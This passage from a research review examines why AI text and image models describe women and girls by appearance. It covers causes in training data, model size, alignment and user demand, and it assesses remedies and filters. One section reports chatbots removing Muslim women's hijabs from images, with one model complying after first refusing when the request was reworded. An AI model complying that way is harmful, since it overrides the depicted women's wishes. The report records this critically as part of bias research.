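*BIASEDTALES-ML*, a larger collection in eight languages, suggests that how models describe girls may vary by language. It contains about 350,000 stories for six-year-olds written by three small models. In both 8-billion-parameter models, words for caring and cooperative qualities were more common in stories for girls in every language analysed. In stories for boys, Qwen-3-8B used more words for intellect, especially in Arabic and Russian, while Llama 3.1 8B used more words for agency, especially in Japanese and Spanish. The smallest model showed almost no difference between girls and boys,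 apparently because its stories were too generic.

### The missing evidence about teenagers

The image experiment covered ages 12 to 18, while *BIASEDTALES-ML* specified six-year-olds and the other text studies used bedtime tales or stories simple enough for a child. None of these studies shows how a model describes a 14-year-old girl in a novel for teenagers, a school newspaper or a photo caption. Descriptions of looks could begin to turn into sexualisation at that age, and requests for bedtime stories are unlikely to reveal this.

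Researchers could use harmless prompts to study how models describe girls. They could ask a model for reports on a school science fair, changing only the winner's age and sex, and measure how much of each report is about the winner's looks and how much is about the project. If the share about looks rose during the teenage years for girls but not for boys, that would be an early warning, even if no single report contained an objectionable word.

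## Where do objectifying descriptions come from?

Training data is the best-supported cause of objectifying descriptions, because the text and captioned pictures that models learn from link women with looks and sex. There is less evidence about what model size, alignment training and users' demands contribute, or about whether models copy this pattern or exaggerate it.

### Words linked with women in web text

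In *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022) examined two widely used sets of embeddings, GloVe and fastText. Both were built from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, using pages up to 2014 for GloVe and up to May 2017 for fastText. The researchers scored each word by how much closer it was to words for women than to words for men. They then took the 1,000 words most strongly associated with each sex and used a program to group related words, so they did not choose the topics in advance.

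The men's clusters included engineering, big technology companies, religion, sport and violence. The women's included appearance, kitchens, sexual content and slurs against women. Caliskan and her colleagues also used about 20,000 words that people had rated for pleasantness and dominance (how much control a word conveys). Words more strongly associated with men tended to be rated more dominant, and words more strongly associated with women tended to be rated more pleasant. So web text from before GPT-2 already contained the mixture of praise and low power found in model-written personas and stories.

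This evidence helps to separate the causes, because embeddings come from text alone, without raters or users. But embeddings average over every use of a word. "Woman" could lie near sexual words mainly because pornographic sites use both constantly, which would reveal little about how other writers describe women. Pornography can't be the whole explanation, though, because *Discovering and Interpreting Biased Concepts in Online Communities* (2020) found a similar division in embeddings from Google News. Clusters that leaned towards women included "lipsticks", "beautiful" and "cutest", while those that leaned towards men often concerned leadership, sport and strength.

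The best-known figure from the study by Caliskan and colleagues is less secure. They found that 77 per cent of the 1,000 most frequent words in GloVe were associated more with men than with women, which they call a masculine default. The share fell to 65 per cent of the top 10,000 words and 55 per cent of the top 100,000. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) found that such scores depend strongly on how common a word is. In GloVe, frequent words tend to score as more male, and rarer words as more female, than their meanings would suggest. The method may therefore have produced part of the 77 per cent. Frequency alone seems less likely to explain why lipstick is associated with women and engineering with men.

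More recent training text shows a milder pattern. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a large open collection of web text for training language models. In this collection, "woman" is associated with words including "love", "dating" and "family", and "man" with words including "god", "police" and "good". In a sample from a version filtered for educational value, "woman" is associated with "pregnancy", "cancer", "mother" and "children", and "man" slightly with "war", "great" and "king". None of these words is about looks. The filter seems to have shifted the stereotype of women from romantic partners to patients and mothers, so a developer's choice of text can change the stereotype without portraying women as more powerful.

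### Pictures and their captions

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, audited LAION-400M. This dataset was used to train OpenCLIP, the model that most strongly linked emotion with women in shirts rather than women in bras. They typed ordinary words into a search page LAION's curators provided. Searches for "Latina", "Indian", "aunty" and even "abuela" (Spanish for "grandmother") returned pictures from pornographic websites.

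The search page used CLIP to find pictures, so CLIP's biases may have contributed to these results. To check, Birhane and colleagues searched the captions directly for three words and counted how many matching entries also contained a term from a short list that included "porn" and "sex".

| Word in the caption | Matching entries | Share with a listed term |
|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34.1% |
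| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% |

These shares may be too high. The list also included "hot" and "adult", and the check covered web addresses as well as captions. If the program looked for those letters anywhere, it would have counted "photo" and "hotel". The collection's automatic labels marked 9,327 of the 11,782 flagged "desi" pictures as unlikely to be explicit. Birhane and colleagues take this as a sign that the labels are unreliable, but a list that was too broad would produce the same mismatch. They also didn't count a masculine word such as "Latino", so the figures don't compare women with men.

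Even if the true share for "Latina" were half as large, about one entry in seven would be sexual. A model that learns what "Latina" means from such captions will probably sexualise the women it depicts. Consistent with this, Stable Diffusion generated sexualised pictures of women from Venezuela and Colombia after training on a later LAION collection.

Collecting more data does not dilute the problem. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, 2023) reports that hateful content rose by nearly 12 per cent between LAION-400M and a collection of about two billion pictures. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) sets out the measure, which covers hateful, targeted and aggressive captions in samples of 3.2 million and 12.8 million entries. Hate-speech detectors tend to miss compliments, so the increase is evidence about contempt more than about objectification. The 2023 audit also found that filtering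 by image alone leaves harmful captions in place.

### Abstract men and concrete women

In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Douglas Guilbeault and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan look for a deeper cause of objectifying descriptions. They took about 103,000 English words and phrases rated from 1 (abstract, like "belief") to 5 (concrete, like "chair") and measured how strongly 12 language models associated each one with men or women.

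In all 12 models, more masculine terms tended to be more abstract. The correlation between masculinity and concreteness averaged −0.174. Average concreteness was 3.42 for the most feminine tenth of terms and 2.83 for the most masculine tenth. Among words for communication, for example, "crying", "singing" and "whisper" were concrete and feminine, while "justify", "condone" and "vindicate" were abstract and masculine.

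This pattern could favour bodily descriptions of women. If the words near "she" in training text are generally more concrete, a model will tend to describe things a reader can picture about Ruth, such as her hair, but Paul's plans and doubts. This could happen even if the training text contained no particular opinion about women's looks. Guilbeault and Desikan also cite a study of more than half a million LinkedIn recommendations, in which writers were more likely to recommend men in abstract terms and women in concrete ones.

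But a correlation of −0.174 is small. Squaring it gives 0.03, so a term's lean towards men or women accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in concreteness. For single words the correlation was −0.085, or less than 1 per cent of the variation, and for phrases it was −0.252, or about 6 per cent. The correlation also concerns concepts in general, most of which don't describe people.

Concrete words aren't necessarily about bodies, either. "Hammer" and "radar" are concrete, as are "beard" and "jawline", which were typical of the personas of men. "Beautiful" expresses a judgement and doesn't name anything that a reader could touch. Emotions are a further difficulty. Nobody can see or touch regret, so this pattern alone would predict fewer feelings in stories about women, whereas recent chatbot stories seem to contain more. (A heroine who cries would fit the pattern better than one who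 regrets.)

The study's findings about grammar relate more closely to agency. Verbs leaned towards men and nouns for physical things leaned towards women, which could mean that men are more often described as doing things. Caliskan and colleagues also found more verbs among men's words, at least in fastText. However, they found that adverbs were typical of the words most strongly associated with women, whereas in the first study adverbs leaned towards men across the whole vocabulary.

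Guilbeault and Desikan then examined experiments where people and models saw a word and gave the first three words that came to mind. More abstract words drew more masculine responses. Averaged over 12 ways of scoring the responses, the correlation was −0.18 for people, −0.22 for Llama 3, −0.18 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and −0.14 for Mistral. The pattern therefore extends to words that models produce, and these models reproduced it about as strongly as people. However, this comparison depends on the scoring method. With OpenAI's embeddings alone, the correlation was −0.21 for people but −0.35 for Llama 3, which would have suggested that Llama 3 exaggerates the pattern.

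The free associations are weaker evidence for the explanation of bodily descriptions. Someone who sees "chair" may well answer "table", which is also concrete. Since the embeddings tend to score concrete words as feminine, part of the correlation could appear even if gender had no influence on the answers. No task involved describing a woman or a man, and the researchers call their evidence correlational.

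### Women as the exception to a default

A different explanation is markedness. A writer who assumes that surgeons are men can write "the surgeon" without mentioning gender. If the surgeon is a woman, the writer may mention that first, and then has a reason to say more about her. Caliskan and colleagues therefore expected more adjectives and adverbs to be associated with women, and they did find more of them among the words most associated with women than among those most associated with men.

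There is good evidence that web text treats men as the default. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (2022) found, in three studies and three replications, that "person" is closer in meaning to "man" than to "woman". It used word embeddings drawn from more than 630 billion words of Common Crawl, according to Scientific American. Caliskan and colleagues cite a similar finding that models that match pictures with words treated images of women as departures from the default "person".

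Markedness can explain why a woman gets more description, but not why the description is about her hair. A writer could add something about her career instead, and the words that marked women in some personas did include "independent". To produce a sketch like Ruth's, markedness has to combine with an existing link between women and looks. Race also complicates the explanation. If being marked drew attention to the body, descriptions of women of colour should be the most physical, but in the newer personas by open models, the most physical word list was the one for White women.

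Comparing occupations would allow a cleaner test. A male nurse departs from the default just as a female surgeon does. If models describe the looks of male nurses more than those of female nurses, markedness is probably the cause. If women get more physical description in both jobs, the link between women and looks is the better explanation. A researcher would also need to check the model's own default, because recent chatbots write about women more often than men in most occupations.

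### Do larger models learn stronger stereotypes?

In *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) found that, on one measure, more capable models represented what a woman is less subtly. They tested 16 models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, Llama and Mistral families, with between 60 million and 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They gave each model sentence openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and recorded the probability of endings such as "a man", "a woman" and "nonbinary". Other openings mentioned a uterus, a prostate or chromosomes.

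The score is higher when a model favours the conventional ending over the others. It was positive for every model and rose from 0.42 for the smallest to 3.22 for Mixtral 8x7B, which has 46.7 billion parameters. The rank correlation between size and score was 0.89. The larger models also tended to be newer and to have different training text, so size may not explain the whole increase. But within each family, the largest model scored higher than the smallest.

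A stronger association between being a woman and having a uterus is not objectification. It might make a model more likely to treat womanhood as a matter of the body, but Hafner and colleagues did not test how their models describe anyone's looks or thoughts. A larger model also predicts its training text more accurately, and most sentences about testosterone in that text probably concern men. Still, the audit gives good reason to doubt that gender stereotypes will disappear simply because models get larger. This is consistent with the bedtime stories, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the widest gap between sons and daughters.

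### What alignment training removes and leaves

*Do language models have an issue with gender?*, an article by Hafner for Oxford University, argues that alignment and similar methods stop models from producing the worst stereotypes but leave their underlying concept of gender unchanged. The drop in open contempt between GPT-2 and ChatGPT fits the first part of this claim. The second part is an interpretation, because the audit tested only pretrained models and so did not compare any model before and after alignment training.

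Two related findings support her, though neither is about descriptions of looks. Hafner and colleagues cite Hofmann and others, who found that methods meant to reduce bias made models' open statements about Black people less negative but strengthened hidden prejudice against speakers of a Black American dialect. Caliskan and colleagues cite Gonen and Goldberg, who showed that common methods for removing gender bias from embeddings leave enough of that bias to recover it.

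Appearance bias is especially likely to survive because raters who see only sketches of Ruth can't compare them with sketches of Paul. If both answers describe her hair, choosing between them can't train the model to leave it out. Raters who enjoy vivid, flattering portraits could strengthen the habit, although this is speculation.

GPT-3.5's stories fit what alignment training might produce. They contain less about characters' looks than people's stories do, but there is still a gap between heroines and heroes. The comparison didn't include GPT-3.5 before alignment training, so it can't show which stage of training was responsible. Alignment training may also have a deeper effect than Hafner suggests, because it probably contributed to the shift from mostly male characters in older models' texts to many female doctors and engineers in later ones.

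### What users ask for

Users can also train sexualisation into a model. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) studied CivitAI, a website where people share image models and adapters. An adapter is a small add-on that changes what an image model draws. Its maker trains it on a modest set of pictures. The researchers collected data on more than 40 million images and 230,000 models and adapters, up to the end of 2024.

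The share of images that the site rated unsuitable for a general audience rose from 41 per cent in January 2023 to 80 per cent in December 2024. Among models and adapters with the tag "woman", 21 per cent also had the tag "sexy", compared with 1.3 per cent of those with the tag "man". In a sample of about 40,000 images, women outnumbered men six to one and looked about 24 years old on average, while the men looked about 31. The gap in explicitness was smaller than the gap in tags, with 85 per cent of the images of women and 74 per cent of the images of men rated above the mildest level.

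Wagner and Cetinic also gave the ten most downloaded standalone models the one-word prompts "woman" and "man". The women in the pictures were mostly nude, and many of the men wore professional clothes. Two original versions of Stable Diffusion, from which most of these models derive, showed the same bias less strongly. This is the clearest sign that further training by users adds to the bias a model learned from the web, although the published comparison shows only one picture per prompt from each model.

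The makers of adapters did not intend all of this. To train an adapter, they need a caption for each picture, and many use a program to write the captions. Among the most popular adapters whose captioning program Wagner and Cetinic could identify, more than 70 per cent had captions that used the vocabulary of Danbooru, an anime picture website with many sexual tags. About half of the adapters with readable captions had at least one sexual tag, and 5.6 per cent had tags that usually refer to sexualised drawings of minors. Someone who wants to teach a model a drawing style may therefore also teach it to describe women in sexual terms.

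CivitAI's users are not typical of people who use image generators. Some may have gone there because other services refuse sexual requests, which would raise the site's share of explicit images without a change in overall demand. The study also can't explain why a chatbot gives a harbour manager chestnut hair when nobody asked for it. User demand explains how some image models became more sexualised after release, but the bias existed before those users arrived.

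### An experiment to separate copying from exaggeration

A model copies the bias in its training text if its descriptions of women and men differ as much as the text's do, and amplifies that bias if they differ more. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) warned that word embeddings can amplify stereotypes as well as reflect them. In the nearest existing test on stories, researchers further trained GPT-2 on very short stories and found a larger gender gap in descriptions of appearance in its output than in human stories. But GPT-2 had first been trained on millions of web pages, so the extra bias may have come from those.

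A better experiment would train a model from scratch on an open collection such as FineWeb, after setting some pages aside. Researchers would find passages in those pages that introduce a woman or a man, cut each one after the opening words, and have the model continue it. They would then compare the model's continuations with the originals:

> gap = share of appearance words in descriptions of women − share in descriptions of men
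>
> amplification = gap in the model's continuations ÷ gap in the original passages

A result of 1 would mean that the model had copied the gap, and a result of 2 would mean that it had doubled it. Repeating the calculation with words for plans and opinions would show whether mentions of women's and girls' looks had replaced mentions of their thoughts.

The researchers would have to control the temperature, a setting that determines how strongly a model favours its most probable tokens. Hafner and colleagues point out that users of a model at low temperature mostly see the likeliest completions. This can exaggerate a difference between women and men that the model learned accurately from its training text. Suppose a model has learned to continue "She is" with a word about looks 60 per cent of the time and a word about work 40 per cent of the time, and the reverse for "He is". At a temperature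 of 1 it reproduces those rates, so the gap between women and men is 20 percentage points. At 0.5 each probability is squared and rescaled, which gives 69 and 31 per cent, a gap of 38 points. At 0 the model always describes women by their looks and men by their work.

So the first measurement should use a temperature of 1, where a ratio above 1 would point to the learning itself. Repeating it at the lower temperatures that products use would show how much lowering the temperature adds. The researchers could then put the same model through alignment training and measure again after each step to see whether raters narrow the gap, widen it or only make the descriptions more polite.

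## What reduces objectifying descriptions, and at what cost?

Developers can try to reduce objectifying descriptions by changing the training data, the alignment training or the wording of requests, or by filtering the output. Studies of these remedies mostly measured outcomes related to objectification, such as which emotions a model assigns to people, who appears in a picture or how much skin it shows. None tested whether a remedy makes a model write about a woman's plans instead of her appearance.

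### Changing what a model learns from

Removing the worst material before training is a limited remedy. Dinkar and colleagues found that F-Lite's images looked about as sexual as Stable Diffusion's, even though F-Lite was trained on safe-for-work data. A filter for explicit material also leaves in novels that introduce their heroines by describing their figures.

Developers can instead add training examples in which only the gender changes. If a model sees the same passage about a woman and about a man, each followed by the same answer, it learns that gender doesn't help to predict the answer. Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, tried this on Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model. The model read 1,000 captions about people, each in a female and a male version, and chose the person's likely emotions from a list of 26. The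 researchers then tested, for each emotion, whether the model chose it significantly more often for one sex.

For training, they took 100 other captions that people had labelled with emotions, and gave the female and male versions the same labels. They compared this training with three changes to the prompt.

| Remedy | Emotions with a significant difference between women and men |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 26 |
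| Telling the model to disregard any gender bias | 1 of 26 (borderline) |
| Showing it a woman and a man with the same emotions | 5 of 26 |
| Asking it to explain its reasoning, with a worked example | 1 of 26 |
| Further training on swapped captions | 0 of 26 |

Herbert and colleagues conclude that meaningful reductions in bias require training. However, the untreated model showed a difference for only one emotion, pleasure, and chance alone could produce one such result in 26 tests. With so little bias to remove, the drop from one difference to none is weak evidence for training. GPT-5 mini showed no significant differences without any remedy.

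The failure of the paired examples is more informative. With them, the model chose far more emotions per caption, which makes small differences easier to detect. But the trained model chose even more emotions and showed no differences.

The researchers also trained one copy of the model on 200 captions about women and another on 200 captions about men, then gave both the same captions with gender removed. The copy trained on women chose "suffering" 79 times and "fear" 23 times, while the copy trained on men chose "suffering" 20 times and "fear" 59 times. So a few hundred examples can change how a model labels people's feelings, even if the imbalance in them is accidental.

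The study examined the feelings a model attributes to people, but it did not measure objectification. The model picked words from a list and never described anyone, so the same training might have no effect on how it writes a character sketch.

### When people's preferences make things worse

Alignment training can reduce objectification only if the preferences behind it don't favour objectifying answers. Developers of image generators often use a reward model, a program that scores pictures. Several popular reward models were trained on people's choices between pictures. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how pictures change when they are adjusted to score higher. They left the image models unchanged and repeatedly altered the random noise from which each picture starts. Their prompts included "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone".

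The largest effect came from PickScore, a reward model trained on choices that anonymous users made in a web app. It raised the share of pictures that a classifier rated not safe for work by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Such classifiers can be biased against women, but a separate measure of bare skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women. In the published examples, women lose clothes and take up sexualised poses as the score rises.

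Choosing another reward model can cause a different problem. ImageReward and HPS affected sexual content less than PickScore did, but when the prompt did not mention race, they turned more than 80 per cent of pictures of Black people into pictures that a classifier labelled White.

Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted individual pictures rather than retraining a model, so the effect of full alignment training could be larger or smaller. Their study also doesn't cover text. For text, a developer could show raters Ruth's sketch next to Paul's and ask whether both characters have something to decide.

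### Rewriting the request

Changing the request is the easiest remedy because it doesn't require access to the model's training. Users can ask for a heroine's aims and opinions. In persona studies, using a name or an interview format in the prompt reduced the number of stereotyped words. A company can also have a language model rewrite every request.

Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, tested automatic rewriting. ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral each looked for likely biases in 41 image prompts and wrote new versions, usually a different one for each of four pictures. Three image generators then drew pictures from the original and rewritten prompts, 2,460 in total. These are the results for prompts about jobs with Stable Diffusion 3.5:

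| Prompt written by | Women | People who are not white | Jobs that showed only one sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (original) | 39.0% | 25.4% | 12 |
| ChatGPT | 46.6% | 56.9% | 1 |
| Claude | 44.1% | 54.4% | 0 |
| Llama | 45.9% | 47.5% | 7 |
| Mistral | 49.1% | 56.1% | 2 |

There were only 14 job prompts, so each row describes about 60 or 70 people. ChatGPT's rewriting raised the number of women from about 23 of 59 to 27 of 58, a change that could easily be due to chance. The last column is better evidence about gender, since nearly all the original prompts produced only women or only men. The increase in people who are not white is too large to be due to chance.

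The rewriters sometimes changed what the user asked for, especially when the prompt was already detailed. They removed a soldier's gun, and Mistral turned three of four kings of England into women. When a prompt asked for a "sexy Russian model", the rewriters changed the prompt to make her less sexy, although the original had not produced especially sexual pictures. Claude also made her Black. Rewriting took about 20 seconds on the university's hardware, compared with 14 seconds to draw four pictures.

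Peinl measured who appeared in the pictures, not whether they were objectified. A generator could draw equal numbers of female and male pilots and still have every woman pout at the camera. The same method might reduce objectification if the instructions addressed it. Where a system prompt already includes an instruction to add visual detail, it could also include one to give every person something to do.

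A rewriting rule can also create a new cliché. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) examined how image models draw objects for different groups, such as rose gold laptops for women. Changing the prompt narrowed the differences between groups, but the models could produce a new fixed default instead of real variety. Similarly, an instruction to give every heroine an opinion might replace a stock physical detail, such as chestnut hair, with a stock opinion.

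### Does avoiding gender help?

A model can also avoid stereotypes about women by not saying whether a character is a woman, as *Neutrality Bites* illustrates. Six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote 23,800 short continuations of a story in which a bear, cat, pig or other animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a kitchen, and arrives. The researchers compared these with 1,327 continuations that people had written for the river version.

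| Writers | "She" | "He" | "It", "they" or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, all settings | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% |
| Models, river only | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% |
| People, river only | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |

The fair comparison is between the two river rows. The models left gender out more often than people did, and most of the resulting drop was in female characters. The share of female characters was 79 per cent lower than in the human stories, while the share of male characters was 21 per cent lower.

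The paper argues that relying on neutrality amplifies masculine bias, but the figures for individual models make this less certain. OLMo 3 avoided gender most, in 85.3 per cent of its stories, and 3.2 per cent of its animals were female. GPT-5.1 avoided it least, in 33.0 per cent of its stories, and 1.8 per cent of its animals were female. So a model that avoids gender less doesn't necessarily write more female characters. The researchers are also only guessing that developers encouraged neutrality to reduce bias.

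Reducing the number of gendered descriptions doesn't necessarily improve them. If a model stops writing heroines, it will use fewer appearance words for women, but it won't produce more heroines with plans. Replacing gendered words can also cause problems. The researchers suggest that calling a talking pig "it" may objectify the pig more than repeating "the pig" does, and leaving "woman" out of captions can lead to more detail about hair and build. Refusals have a similar weakness, since they don't change what a model writes when it does answer. A fair test of any remedy therefore has to measure both how many women appear and how the model describes them.

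### Filters that see sex in women's bodies

A filter scores a finished picture or text and blocks it if the score passes a threshold, which works only if the score is fair. A 2023 Guardian investigation by the journalists Mauro and Schellmann found that image classifiers of this kind tend to rate pictures of women as more sexual than pictures of men. The Story Exchange reports that in one test, Microsoft's program was 90 per cent confident that a photograph of a pregnant woman's belly was sexually suggestive. A filter that makes this mistake itself sexualises the woman, and may also block her photograph.

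A more systematic test found this bias in some filters but not all. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three public filters on 3,173 artworks showing nudes, which it classed as safe, and 3,043 pornographic pictures.

| Filter | Female nudes in art wrongly flagged | Male nudes in art wrongly flagged | Pornography missed |
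|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8.3% | 5.5% | 4.2% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 35.0% | 35.7% | 5.3% |
| Private Detector | 7.7% | 4.5% | 27.8% |

Developers can't judge a nudity filter only by how equally it treats women and men. NudeNet and Private Detector wrongly flagged women significantly more often than men. OpenNSFW2 treated the sexes about equally, but it flagged more than a third of the art. Private Detector flagged the least art, mainly because it was less likely to flag nudity in general, and it missed over a quarter of the pornography.

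Riccio and colleagues note that writers on art often contrast the subjectivity of the artistic nude with the objectification typical of pornography. Filters that label pictures only as safe or unsafe don't show whether a picture presents a woman as a person. These filters also tend to flag women more than men, which affects research that uses them. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) acknowledges this bias but used such a filter to compare generated pictures of women and men.

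Arab News' *AI chatbots remove hijabs from Muslim women's images, Guardian finds* describes tests in 2026 in which Guardian journalists asked chatbots to change AI-generated portraits of women. ChatGPT and Grok removed a woman's hijab on request but refused to remove a woman's dress. Gemini first refused to remove the hijab, then produced a picture without it when asked to make the woman look more "Western". Claude can't edit images, and its reply was that it would not remove a hijab anyway. When Arab News repeated the hijab test, Gemini complied as well.

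ChatGPT's explanation was that removing a dress would expose the body, whereas a hijab is a head covering. A chatbot's account of its own refusal may not match how the system works, but the results fit a rule against nudity. Such a rule can still allow sexualisation. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026), Grok refused to remove the dress but offered to change it to underwear or a "partial reveal".

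The rule also ignores the woman's wishes. Someone who removes a real woman's hijab from her photograph overrides her decision about what others may see, which is close to what Nussbaum called denial of autonomy. The women in the Guardian's pictures were not real, so nobody's wishes were at stake, but the tests followed a French politician's post of a photograph of a real Muslim woman, altered to show her without her hijab and long-sleeved dress. In a letter to the newspaper Dawn, *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, reports testing 25 paid image tools on uploaded photographs and finding that 22 replaced women's hijabs with generated hair.

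### Fashion, medicine, romance and plot

Simply reducing physical description will damage some texts that need it. A fashion catalogue has to say how a coat hangs on a body, and customers of different builds want to know how it will fit them. But a catalogue can also treat the woman in the coat as a hanger, and picking only thin women makes them look interchangeable. When Peinl's rewriters received "a model on the catwalk", they added plus-sized and non-binary models, which made the group more varied but still presented the models as bodies in clothes. That seems acceptable in a catalogue, where the clothes are the subject, but it would not be in a profile of the same woman.

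Medical writing needs even more freedom. A leaflet on breast cancer must show breasts, and a filter that blocks it could lead to deaths. But Haslam warned that medicine can also dehumanise patients, so how much a document should say about the patient depends on its purpose. A radiologist's report can describe only the lump, but a summary of a consultation should also record that the patient is in pain and wants to delay surgery.

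Characters in romance notice each other's bodies, and a love story would be strange without this. If a model makes the woman passive in a love scene, letting her look back at her partner, want something and sometimes say no would fix the problem. Cutting the physical description would still leave her passive.

A character's looks can also drive the plot. If a burn scar makes strangers stare at a woman, or a thief gets past a guard because she is beautiful, the reader has to know. But this reason for describing looks is easy to abuse, since a writer can always claim that the heroine's beauty matters. The claim is convincing only when some later event would have to change if she looked different.

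### A working rule

These cases suggest that a physical detail belongs in a description if the task or story uses it, and that the description must still include any thoughts, feelings or choices the task calls for. Sexual details about a child are unacceptable in any story.

The second part is easy to check by crossing out every phrase about looks and reading what is left. Ruth's original sketch loses her figure, her hair and her smile, which leaves only her name, age and job. A request for a character calls for more than that, so the sketch fails. Here is a version of the same length, 29 words, that keeps her hair:

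> Ruth Keller, 34, runs the harbour office. She pins up her chestnut hair before boarding ships, suspects two captains of faking logs, and plans to ban both by spring.

Ruth's hair is now part of something she does at work, but the sketch would be just as good without it, because she would still have a suspicion and a plan. The revision loses her warmth, which some users will miss. In the original, her smile only made visitors comfortable. It can return if it helps her investigate, as in "Her warm smile puts captains at ease, and they tell her what their logs leave out."

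The rule applies to one sketch at a time, so it can't reveal an appearance bias that shows only across many. To find that bias, a developer would still have to compare a few hundred sketches of each character, changing only the name and pronouns in the request.
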